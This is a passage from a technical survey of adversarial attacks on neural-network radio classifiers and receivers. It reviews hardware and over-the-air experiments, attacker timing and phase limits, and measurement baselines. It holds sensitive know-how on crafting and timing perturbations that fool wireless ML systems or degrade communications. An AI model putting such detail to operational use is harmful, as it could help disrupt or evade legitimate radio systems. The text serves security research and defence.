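To disturb the friendly receiver as little as possible, they looked for the weakest perturbation that changes the label. Their method, called decoupling direction and norm, adjusts the perturbation's direction δ and its size ε separately. It starts with ε at 1 and repeats three steps:

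1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current waveform and add a step along it, αg/‖g‖, to the direction δ.
2. Cut ε by 5% if the current waveform already fools the classifier, or raise it by 5% if it doesn't.
3. Add εδ/‖δ‖ to the original signal to get the next waveform.

Given enough steps, the perturbation's size settles near the smallest value that still causes an error. With direct access, 100 repetitions reduced accuracy almost to zero at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of about −20 dB.

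Noise added after the perturbation made these waveforms less effective, as it had in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. Xie and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too small and that 100 steps had fitted them too closely to one exact input. They therefore stopped after ten steps and multiplied the result by ten. Ten changes of 5% can't take the size below 0.60 or above 1.63 times its starting value, so the search often stops before reaching the minimum. The multiplication then adds 20 dB. In simulation, this stronger waveform reduced accuracy to about 15% at several noise levels, with a PSR of about −10 dB.

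Xie and colleagues argue that the friendly link stays reliable because the perturbation is weak, but they report no bit error rates. Their argument fits the −20 dB waveform better than the amplified one, which has ten times the power (−10 dB). On the scale used earlier for Flowers and colleagues' results, the amplified perturbation displaces a typical symbol by 0.32, which equals the margin for 16-QAM and is twice the margin for 64-QAM. The margin for 256-QAM, the densest QAM scheme in the dataset, is 0.08. The friendly receiver's filter would remove part of the perturbation, but the denser schemes would probably still need strong error correction.

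The hardware test used NI USRP-2954 software-defined radios. They took signals with an SNR of 30 dB, added the perturbations, joined the windows into one long signal and transmitted it. They then cut the received signal back into windows and classified each one. They don't give the distance or carrier frequency, or say whether the radios shared a clock. They also don't say whether the signal travelled between antennas or through a cable, so the test may not have been over the air. They don't explain how they found the start of each window either. If they lined the windows up with the originals, they removed the timing error that an interceptor would face.

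The table gives their approximate accuracies at high SNR and the loss that the attack caused.

| Test | Clean | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated noise | 94% | 15% | 79 points |
| Simulated noise and 8-bit samples | 80% | 22% | 58 points |
| Hardware | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

The simulation-to-air gap (strictly a simulation-to-hardware gap here) is 14 points against the first simulation and −7 points against the second, 8-bit simulation. The 14 points come entirely from lower clean accuracy on the hardware, since accuracy under attack was the same. The 8-bit simulation is the better comparison because it includes the rounding that Xie and colleagues expected from the radios. By that measure the hardware didn't weaken the attack, but 7 points between rounded figures is too small a difference to suggest that the hardware strengthened it.

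The drop in clean accuracy from 94% to 80% is larger than rounding alone should cause. When a signal fills the range of an 8-bit converter, the rounding error is usually at least 40 dB below the signal, so it is weaker than the noise in a recording with a 30 dB signal-to-noise ratio. The channel noise in the same simulation, or a change in the signal's scale during conversion, may explain some of the drop.

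Xie and colleagues don't report a hardware test with Gaussian noise in place of the perturbation. Clean accuracy at an SNR of 10 dB would be a close substitute, because noise at that level has the same power as a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB, but they say only that clean accuracy on the hardware fell sharply at lower SNRs.

### Demonstrations in Harbin and Houston

*Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory system with three stations, each with a computer and a USRP radio. One station transmits signals with the perturbation already added, which makes this another shared-path attack. The second station classifies the signals and the third decodes them. The signals use differential phase-shift keying, which encodes data in the change of phase from one symbol to the next, with two, four or eight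 phases. The transmitter can protect the signals with error-correcting codes.

The researchers at Harbin Engineering University and Auburn University could run the system over the air or through cables. They implemented the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, each with or without knowledge of the target network. The classifying station received batches of signals with and without the attack, so the clean and attacked results came from the same equipment.

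The original and defended networks performed almost equally without the attack. The attack "greatly reduced" the original network's accuracy, while the defended network stayed significantly more accurate. Tian and colleagues give no accuracies for this system and no communication error rate, although the third station could measure communication errors. They don't say whether the results came from the wireless or the wired mode. They also leave out the distance, the clock arrangement and any correction for frequency or timing. The paper's numerical results come from direct-access attacks on RadioML 2016.10a.

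In the University of Houston master's thesis *Practical implementation of modulation classification and adversarial attacks*, Sultana (2023) used USRP radios to classify BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals over the air. Sultana compared a convolutional network, a ResNet and a network that combines convolutional layers with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information forward through a sequence. The fast gradient sign method significantly reduced the accuracy of all three.

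Sultana's abstract describes an adversary alongside the transmitter and receiver, but doesn't specify whether the adversary transmitted its waveform over the air or software added it to the received samples. Adding it in software is easier with the fast gradient sign method, which needs the exact input. The Houston experiment is therefore stronger evidence about over-the-air classification than about over-the-air attacks.

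As a defence, Sultana proposed a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce realistic data and the other learns to distinguish it from real data. Parts of the thesis also appear in a conference paper by Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues (2022), *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks*. Shtaiwi and colleagues describe injecting the perturbation into "the wireless channels", a phrase researchers in this field also use for simulated attacks.

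### A radiated attack from a separate transmitter

In the clearest over-the-air test since 2023, Li, Lin and colleagues at Clemson University and Florida State University attacked a classifier from a separate transmitter (*Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, 2025).

In their scenario, the victim is the intended receiver, which needs the label to choose a decoder, so a wrong label ruins the message even if the perturbation is weak. In their direct-access test on outdoor signals, an attack raised the receiver's bit error rate from 2.67% to 39.37%.

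The classifier was a transformer, a network that weighs the relations between all parts of its input. Its inputs were the raw samples and features that describe how the signal repeats in time and how its spectrum changes. To train it, the researchers transmitted 21 classes of signal at 2.36 GHz over 5, 10 and 15 metres. They recorded more than 30 million samples outdoors, in a hallway and in a room without a line of sight to the transmitter. Most earlier tests used classifiers trained on signals that had not crossed a real channel.

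Li and colleagues then defended the network by also training it on attacked signals, a method called adversarial training. They computed these attacks with projected gradient descent and scaled each perturbation to match the power of recorded background noise, a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of 0 dB.

For the radiated test, they computed perturbations against the defended network, apparently one for each modulation, and sent them from a USRP B210 while another radio transmitted the signals. In this separate-path attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters. They write that they chose the attacker's power and distance carefully, but give neither. They also don't describe the clocks or any correction for frequency or timing offsets, and report no control in which the attacker's antenna sent ordinary noise.

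| Location | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, direct-access attack | Defended, direct-access attack | Defended, radiated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 92.57% | 5.31% | 67.51% | 20.97% |
| Hallway | 81.67% | 6.94% | 71.20% | 49.37% |
| Room | 83.59% | 6.13% | 67.87% | 50.59% |

The defended network did much worse in the radiated test than under direct access, which is surprising if a channel usually weakens a perturbation. Li and colleagues point to the new channel, unexpected noise, and signals the network hadn't seen before. For outdoor testing, they also mention wind, temperature and humidity. All of these could lower accuracy even without an attack.

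Li and colleagues conclude that the defended network outperformed the undefended one, with accuracies about four to eight times as high. However, they compare the defended network's radiated results with the undefended network's direct-access results. They don't report how the undefended network performed in the radiated test, so the figures don't show how much the defence helped over the air.

### Why the clean baseline needs the same hardware

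O'Shea and colleagues' networks had lost accuracy on radiated signals even without an attack. Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025) at Tribhuvan University in Nepal also measured such a loss in *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*. They trained a network on RadioML 2018.01A and signals they generated in GNU Radio, then tested it on live signals from an inexpensive RTL-SDR receiver. Accuracy was 93.48% on the test set, about 86% on recordings of real signals and about 80% in live operation. They attribute the decline to fading, movement and carrier frequency offsets. The live tests included a home-built FM transmitter and commercial broadcasts, so a different mix of modulations may also have contributed.

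If an attacker reduced that network's live accuracy to 70%, it would be 23.5 points below the test-set accuracy, but 13.5 of those points would have been lost even without the attack. Researchers can separate the two losses by transmitting clean signals through the same radios, in the same place and at the same settings.

Training on real recordings doesn't remove the problem. Before adversarial training, Li and colleagues' network averaged 64.93% accuracy at distances and powers it hadn't been trained on. At new locations, it averaged 57.59% with familiar distances and powers and 55.29% with unfamiliar ones. In the worst test with familiar distances and powers, a network trained on recordings from the room and the outdoor site scored 21.63% in the hallway with no attacker present. The defended network scored almost the same, 20.97%, under the outdoor attack.

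The published figures therefore don't show whether the perturbation lost some of its effect in the outdoor test or became far more damaging. Suppose the defended network would have scored 80% on clean stored signals, so that the direct-access attack lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. The radiated attack lowered accuracy by only 9 points if the network would have scored 30% on clean signals during that test, but by 54 points if it would have scored 75%.

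Clean accuracy from another dataset can't serve as the baseline either, because it can vary widely between datasets. VT-CNN2, the network Sadeghi and Larsson attacked in 2018, scored 54.17% on RadioML 2016.10a and 88.64% on Li and colleagues' recordings. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the older dataset, such as AM and FM windows that contain little except noise. Another likely cause is that RadioML 2016.10a includes signals with SNRs down to −20 dB, which no classifier could identify reliably.

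Tian and colleagues define two measures that allow a more detailed comparison. Their attack success rate is the share of all signals that the network identifies correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. Their attack mistake rate is the share that it identifies wrongly without the attack and correctly with it. The loss of accuracy is the difference between them:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}} = \text{attack success rate} - \text{attack mistake rate}$$

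In software, researchers can classify the same window with and without the perturbation, but with radios they have to send the two versions separately. Fresh noise or a change in the channel can then alter the label even if the perturbation has no effect. Sending each clean signal twice would show how often that happens. If 5% of the labels changed from correct to wrong between two clean transmissions, a 5% attack success rate would not be evidence that the attack works.

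### Competing claims to the first demonstration

Several groups call their hardware work a first, but they tested different things. The earliest radio test among them, Northeastern University's from 2020, targeted a classifier that identifies individual transmitters.

Three tests on modulation classifiers followed within a short period. Xie and colleagues' paper dates from January 2022. They call their use of hardware innovative but don't claim to be first. They compare their result with "similar experiments" from 2019 that left accuracy at 40% to 50%. Tian and colleagues submitted their paper on 31 January 2022 and published it in October, after a revision. Sandler and colleagues made their claim in February 2022, limiting it to attacks broadcast over a real line-of-sight channel. Xie and colleagues' test would contradict that claim only if it used antennas with a clear path between them,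 and they don't say whether it did.

Liu and colleagues made the broadest claim in 2023, when they called their system, RAFA, the "first hardware-implemented adversarial attack platform" against wireless systems that use machine learning. They attacked one communication system and one sensing system, and had to account for the attacker not being synchronised with the legitimate device. Northeastern's radio test was earlier, so the claim holds only if "platform" means more than an attack carried out with radios. *Magmaw*, from 2025, also describes a real-time attack platform built on software-defined radio. It targets communication systems in which neural networks replace the usual stages of the transmitter and receiver, so it has no bearing on who first tested attacks on modulation classifiers in hardware.

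Li and colleagues use "for the first time" to refer to showing that their own defence works under a real wireless attack. The phrase would be too broad as a claim about any defended modulation classifier, because Tian and colleagues had already compared an original and a defended network on radio hardware. Sandler and colleagues had also already carried out a separate-path attack on a modulation classifier over the air, broadcasting a perturbation from a second radio in 2022. Li and colleagues extended such tests outdoors and to a separate room, and they were the first of these groups to publish accuracies for a defended modulation classifier under a radiated attack.

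## Timing tests with attackers that must react to a live signal

Unlike a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, a separate attacker usually doesn't know when the signal will start, so it has to either react to the signal or transmit all the time. Three studies from 2025 examined how errors in timing or phase affect such an attacker, but none attacked a modulation classifier. Two attacked systems that identify individual transmitters, and the third attacked a receiver that decodes images, video, speech and text.

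### The deadline

An attacker who reacts has to detect the signal, find its timing, switch to transmitting and get the perturbation to the receiver before the classifier's window ends. Let T be the time between the signal reaching the attacker and the attacker starting to transmit. The signal travels a distance $d_{ta}$ to the attacker, the perturbation travels $d_{ar}$ to the receiver, and the direct path from transmitter to receiver has length $d_{tr}$. With c for the speed of light, the perturbation reaches the receiver later than the start of the signal by

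$$D = T + \frac{d_{ta} + d_{ar} - d_{tr}}{c}$$

If the perturbation arrives $D$ seconds late, it misses the first $D f_s$ samples of the signal, where $f_s$ is the sample rate. Suppose the attacker reacts in 37 microseconds and the route through the attacker is 300 metres longer than the direct path, which adds 1 microsecond. At 1 million samples per second, the perturbation misses the first 38 samples, or 30% of a 128-sample window that starts with the signal. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly across the window, 70% of the first-order effect remains, and the attacker needs about 3 dB more power to restore the full effect. At 10 million samples per second, the same delay makes the perturbation miss 380 samples, or almost three windows.

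Faster hardware can't make every attack possible. To compute a perturbation from the whole window, the attacker must wait for the window's last sample, which reaches the receiver directly at least as soon as anything the attacker sends in response. Unless the attacker knows the signal in advance, the perturbation has to be universal or specific to a modulation, and identifying the modulation also takes time.

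The deadline matters less for long transmissions. A 10-millisecond signal at a million samples a second fills 78 windows of 128 samples, and an attacker who starts a millisecond late misses fewer than eight of them. That might be enough against an interceptor that combines the labels from many windows, but not against a reactive jammer that acts on the first label.

### How quickly radios react

*VeriFi* (2018), which describes a system for testing wireless devices, measured the reaction time of a jammer built on a USRP N210 software-defined radio. The jammer reacted in as little as 8 microseconds for some actions, but took at least 37 microseconds when it first had to read bytes from the packet's header. Switching from receiving to transmitting took nanoseconds because the radio has separate circuits for each.

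Such speeds require special design. *Air Dominance in Sensor Networks* (2013) explains that software-defined radios commonly send their samples to a computer for processing, which adds long and unpredictable delays. Its system ran entirely on the radio's programmable chip and microcontroller and reacted in tens of microseconds. *Silence is Golden* (2013) cites a much longer estimated delay of over a millisecond to sense a signal and another 50 microseconds to switch.

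An attacker that knows in advance when to transmit can still be too late. *When the UE Turns Adversary* (2026) describes a 5G jammer that learns from the network's scheduling messages which time slot to attack. In one set-up, the attacker retuned the radio after each message, which took about 3 milliseconds, so the jamming burst consistently arrived after the slot had ended. An attacker that listens and transmits on the same frequency could avoid this delay.

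The table shows how many samples each reaction time would cost, ignoring the extra distance.

| Reaction time | At 1 million samples a second | At 10 million samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 microseconds | 8 samples, or 6% of a 128-sample window | 80 samples, or 8% of a 1,024-sample window |
| 37 microseconds | 37 samples, or 29% of a window | 370 samples, or 36% of a window |
| 1.05 milliseconds | 1,050 samples, or about 8 windows | 10,500 samples, or about 10 windows |
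| 3 milliseconds | 3,000 samples, or about 23 windows | 30,000 samples, or about 29 windows |

An attacker that reacts quickly can still misalign its perturbation with the signal. *Magmaw* points out that, because of latency, sensing the power on a channel doesn't reveal a signal's exact timing. If the delay varies by a few microseconds between attempts, the perturbation lands on different samples each time. In Virginia Tech's simulations, a shift of only four samples weakened the attack.

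### A late perturbation against an unaligned one

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues compared a perturbation that starts late with one that isn't aligned at all. Their target identifies individual transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio system for small devices such as sensors. They recorded ten transmitters from two metres away in an office, at a million samples a second.

Each LoRa packet starts with eight identical, publicly known preambles, which the receiver uses for synchronisation. An attacker can use them too. With the settings in this study, each preamble lasts 1.024 milliseconds, so all eight take up 8,192 samples. Ma and colleagues tested three ways of adding a universal perturbation:

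- The perturbation covered the whole signal in perfect alignment.
- The attacker synchronised on the first two preambles, waited a further 0 to 1 millisecond, then added the perturbation. By the timings above, this left between 63% and 75% of the preambles perturbed.
- The attacker transmitted continuously without synchronising, so the perturbation might not line up with the signal.

Perfect alignment worked best, followed by the synchronised attack and then the unsynchronised one. In this test, perturbing about two-thirds of the signal after synchronising was better than perturbing all of it without synchronising. Ma and colleagues plot success against power but don't quote a success rate for each strategy.

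With more power, the synchronised attack succeeded almost as often as the perfectly aligned one, perhaps partly because both were approaching the same limit. A strong universal perturbation makes the network label every packet as coming from the same device. With ten devices, that label is right a tenth of the time, so success levels off at 90%.

Ma and colleagues emulated the timing in software and never transmitted a perturbation. Instead, they added perturbations to the network's input, a spectrogram processed to reduce the effect of the channel. Over the air, the signal and perturbation waveforms would combine before the receiver computed the spectrogram, and the result generally wouldn't equal the sum of two separately processed spectrograms. For the same reason, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) here doesn't correspond directly to a ratio of radio powers.

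The test may also understate how much a delay weakens the attack. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the unperturbed part of the signal, which suggests that the rest of the perturbation stayed in its intended position. An attacker with an unpredictable delay would miss the start of the signal and also misalign the rest of the perturbation.

In a harder test, the attacker synchronised in the same way but designed the perturbation using different devices and a different type of network from the target's. At a PSR of −18 dB, the classifier mislabelled 81.7% of packets, while noise of equal power caused almost no errors. (The paper's conclusion gives 80.5%.) Another test suggests that the attacker could prepare well in advance, because a perturbation based on recordings from August and September 2022 worked about as well on signals recorded the following December and January.

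Alignment probably helps against modulation classifiers too, but the synchronisation method might not carry over. Receiving two LoRa preambles takes 2,048 samples, enough to fill sixteen 128-sample windows. A signal of unknown modulation may also have no preamble that the attacker recognises. Even an attacker who synchronises perfectly with the signal doesn't know where a blind classifier will start its window. In Intellisense's radiated test, a perturbation sent with random delays still fooled a modulation classifier with only a moderate loss of effectiveness, so alignment may matter less there than in the LoRa test.

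### Random phase in satellite fingerprinting

An attacker who gets the timing right may still not know the phase. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested how much not knowing the phase matters when attacking a system that checks whether messages really come from Iridium communications satellites. A neural network reduces each message's header to a fingerprint, a short list of numbers. The system accepts the message if the fingerprint is close enough to a stored example from the same transmitter.

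The attacker knows the network's parameters and wants it to reject genuine messages. Smailes and colleagues optimised a single jamming waveform on 1, 10 or 100 recorded headers to push each jammed header's fingerprint as far as possible from the original. One version kept the phase fixed, and the other rotated the waveform by a random angle after each use. They tested both on new messages, with a threshold that accepted 95% of messages when there was no attack.

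With random phase, the waveform made the system reject half of all genuine messages at a PSR between about −40 and −30 dB. In earlier work, Gaussian noise needed about −3 dB to do the same. Designing the waveform for a known phase gave similar results at best and often worse ones, especially at higher power.

Smailes and colleagues think the fixed-phase waveforms were overfitted, meaning that they relied on details of the headers used to design them. A short calculation supports this. Let J(r) be the average fingerprint distance that waveform r causes on the design headers at a fixed phase. For waveforms of equal power,

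$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[J(e^{j\theta} r)] \le \max_\theta J(e^{j\theta} r) \le \max_{r'} J(r')$$

On the headers used for the design, the best fixed-phase waveform therefore does at least as well as one designed for random phase. A worse result must come from an imperfect search or from the switch to new headers.

The attacker's goal probably explains why random phase weakened the attack so little, even though it cancels a perturbation's first-order effect on a classifier. If M is the matrix that describes how small changes in the input alter the fingerprint, a waveform r moves the fingerprint by roughly ‖Mr‖. Rotating the waveform by 180° changes r to −r and leaves that distance the same. Against a classifier, the same rotation reverses the first-order change in the loss. A modulation classifier may therefore be harder to attack at an unknown phase than this fingerprinting system.

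Another experiment by Smailes and colleagues fits this explanation. They tried to make the system accept replayed messages as genuine, which means moving the fingerprint towards a particular point rather than just away from one. The success rate barely exceeded 10% without phase alignment, but reached about 30% with it. Even with alignment, it stayed below 10% until the added waveform was strong enough to replace the original signal.

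The jamming test provides less evidence about timing. Smailes and colleagues assume that the attacker can't align perfectly with the signal's symbols, but the random changes they describe affect only the phase. They recommend preparing a waveform in advance and sending it in time with the header, since reacting in real time is difficult and needs high-end equipment. The attacker would have to predict when the header will arrive, because waiting to detect it means missing part of it.

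Small timing errors might do little harm in this system. The signals have 25 million samples a second, and a filter limits the jamming waveform to frequencies below about 0.333 MHz. A four-sample delay therefore shifts the phase of any frequency in the waveform by at most about 19°, whereas in many modulation datasets the same delay is half a symbol.

*SATversary* tested its attacks on two software-defined radios that shared a clock and were connected by cable through a channel emulator, which adds realistic fading and echoes. The researchers didn't radiate the jamming waveforms, although the abstract describes the attacks as evaluated "in the real world". Results were similar for a rural channel with a line of sight, a dense urban channel without one, and a plain cable. This is encouraging for an attacker who can't measure the channel, though the shared clock removed any frequency offset.

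### Continuous transmission in Magmaw

An attacker who transmits continuously has no deadline. *Magmaw*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025 by Chang, Sun and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and KDDI Research, tested this approach over the air. The target is a pair of neural networks, one that converts images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols and another that reconstructs the original from the received signal. The attacker doesn't know the target networks' parameters, the type of data or the modulation, and isn't synchronised with either radio.

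The signals use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which divides data among many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. With capital letters for the signal, perturbation and noise on subcarrier k, the receiver gets

$$Y[k] = H_t[k]S[k] + H_a[k]\,e^{j(\phi - 2\pi f_k \Delta t)}R[k] + W[k]$$

where $f_k$ is the subcarrier's frequency, φ a phase error and Δt a timing error. Chang and colleagues trained a generator network to produce perturbations that work despite random values of both. They also varied the transmitter's channel using a multipath model, and drew the attacker's channel from 2,000 measurements made while moving the attacker's antenna. This is expectation over transformation, with measured channels for part of the distribution. During training they shuffled the perturbation's symbols among the subcarriers as well, since the attacker doesn't know where the transmitter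 puts its data.

The formula covers only small timing errors. OFDM transmitters begin each symbol with a copy of its end, called a cyclic prefix. A delay must fit within this prefix to act as a simple phase rotation on each subcarrier. The prefix here is 16 samples long, or 0.8 microseconds at Wi-Fi's usual 20 MHz bandwidth. Because the attacker transmitted without synchronising, the over-the-air tests probably included larger timing errors than the training did.

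The transmitter and receiver were USRP B210 radios operating at 2.4 GHz, and the attacker used a USRP N310. The tests took place indoors, with and without a line of sight between transmitter and receiver, at a PSR from −20 to −10 dB. *Magmaw* reports the following results:

- Image quality fell by up to 8.04 dB in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to about 6.4 times the squared error. Video quality fell by 8.29 dB.
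- The error in received speech was up to 3.91 times as large as under the attacks used for comparison.
- Received text scored as low as 0.338 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to the original on which an exact match scores 1.
- Networks that classified the received video, or video with sound, made the errors the attacker wanted 81.6% of the time on average. An attacker who knew those networks' parameters did 8.7% better.

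Training for timing and phase errors seems to account for only a small part of the full attack's advantage. On images, the full attack lowered quality by up to 5.68 dB more than a basic universal perturbation, and by up to 4.85 dB more than one trained for time and phase shifts. If both figures come from the same power level, training for shifts improved the basic attack by only 0.83 dB, and most of the remaining advantage would come from training across data types, modulations and other transmission settings.

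Liu and colleagues had already built an attack for an unsynchronised radio, but it targeted only publicly known preambles. Chang and colleagues compared that attack with *Magmaw* at a PSR of −12 dB against a system that locates devices from their Wi-Fi signals. They report that *Magmaw* outperformed the earlier attack by a factor of 1.73 on average.

The lack of synchronisation also made defence harder. A defender who knew the exact perturbation, the attacker's channel and the timing and frequency offsets could subtract the perturbation and cancel the attack completely. Without knowing the offsets, the same defender reduced the attack's effect by at most 21.42%. A modulation classifier that tried to subtract a known universal perturbation would face the same difficulty.

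*Magmaw* is good evidence that a weak, continuous perturbation can disrupt a neural receiver over the air without synchronisation, but it is weaker evidence about modulation classifiers. Distortion in almost any direction makes a reconstructed image worse, whereas a classifier errs only if the distortion favours a wrong label. The video classifiers do produce labels, but they use clips that take far more than 128 radio samples to transmit. The target also corrects for its own channel using known pilot symbols, and the attacker can learn about the channel from the beacons that Wi-Fi receivers send out, whereas a blind, silent interceptor has no known pilots and sends no beacons.
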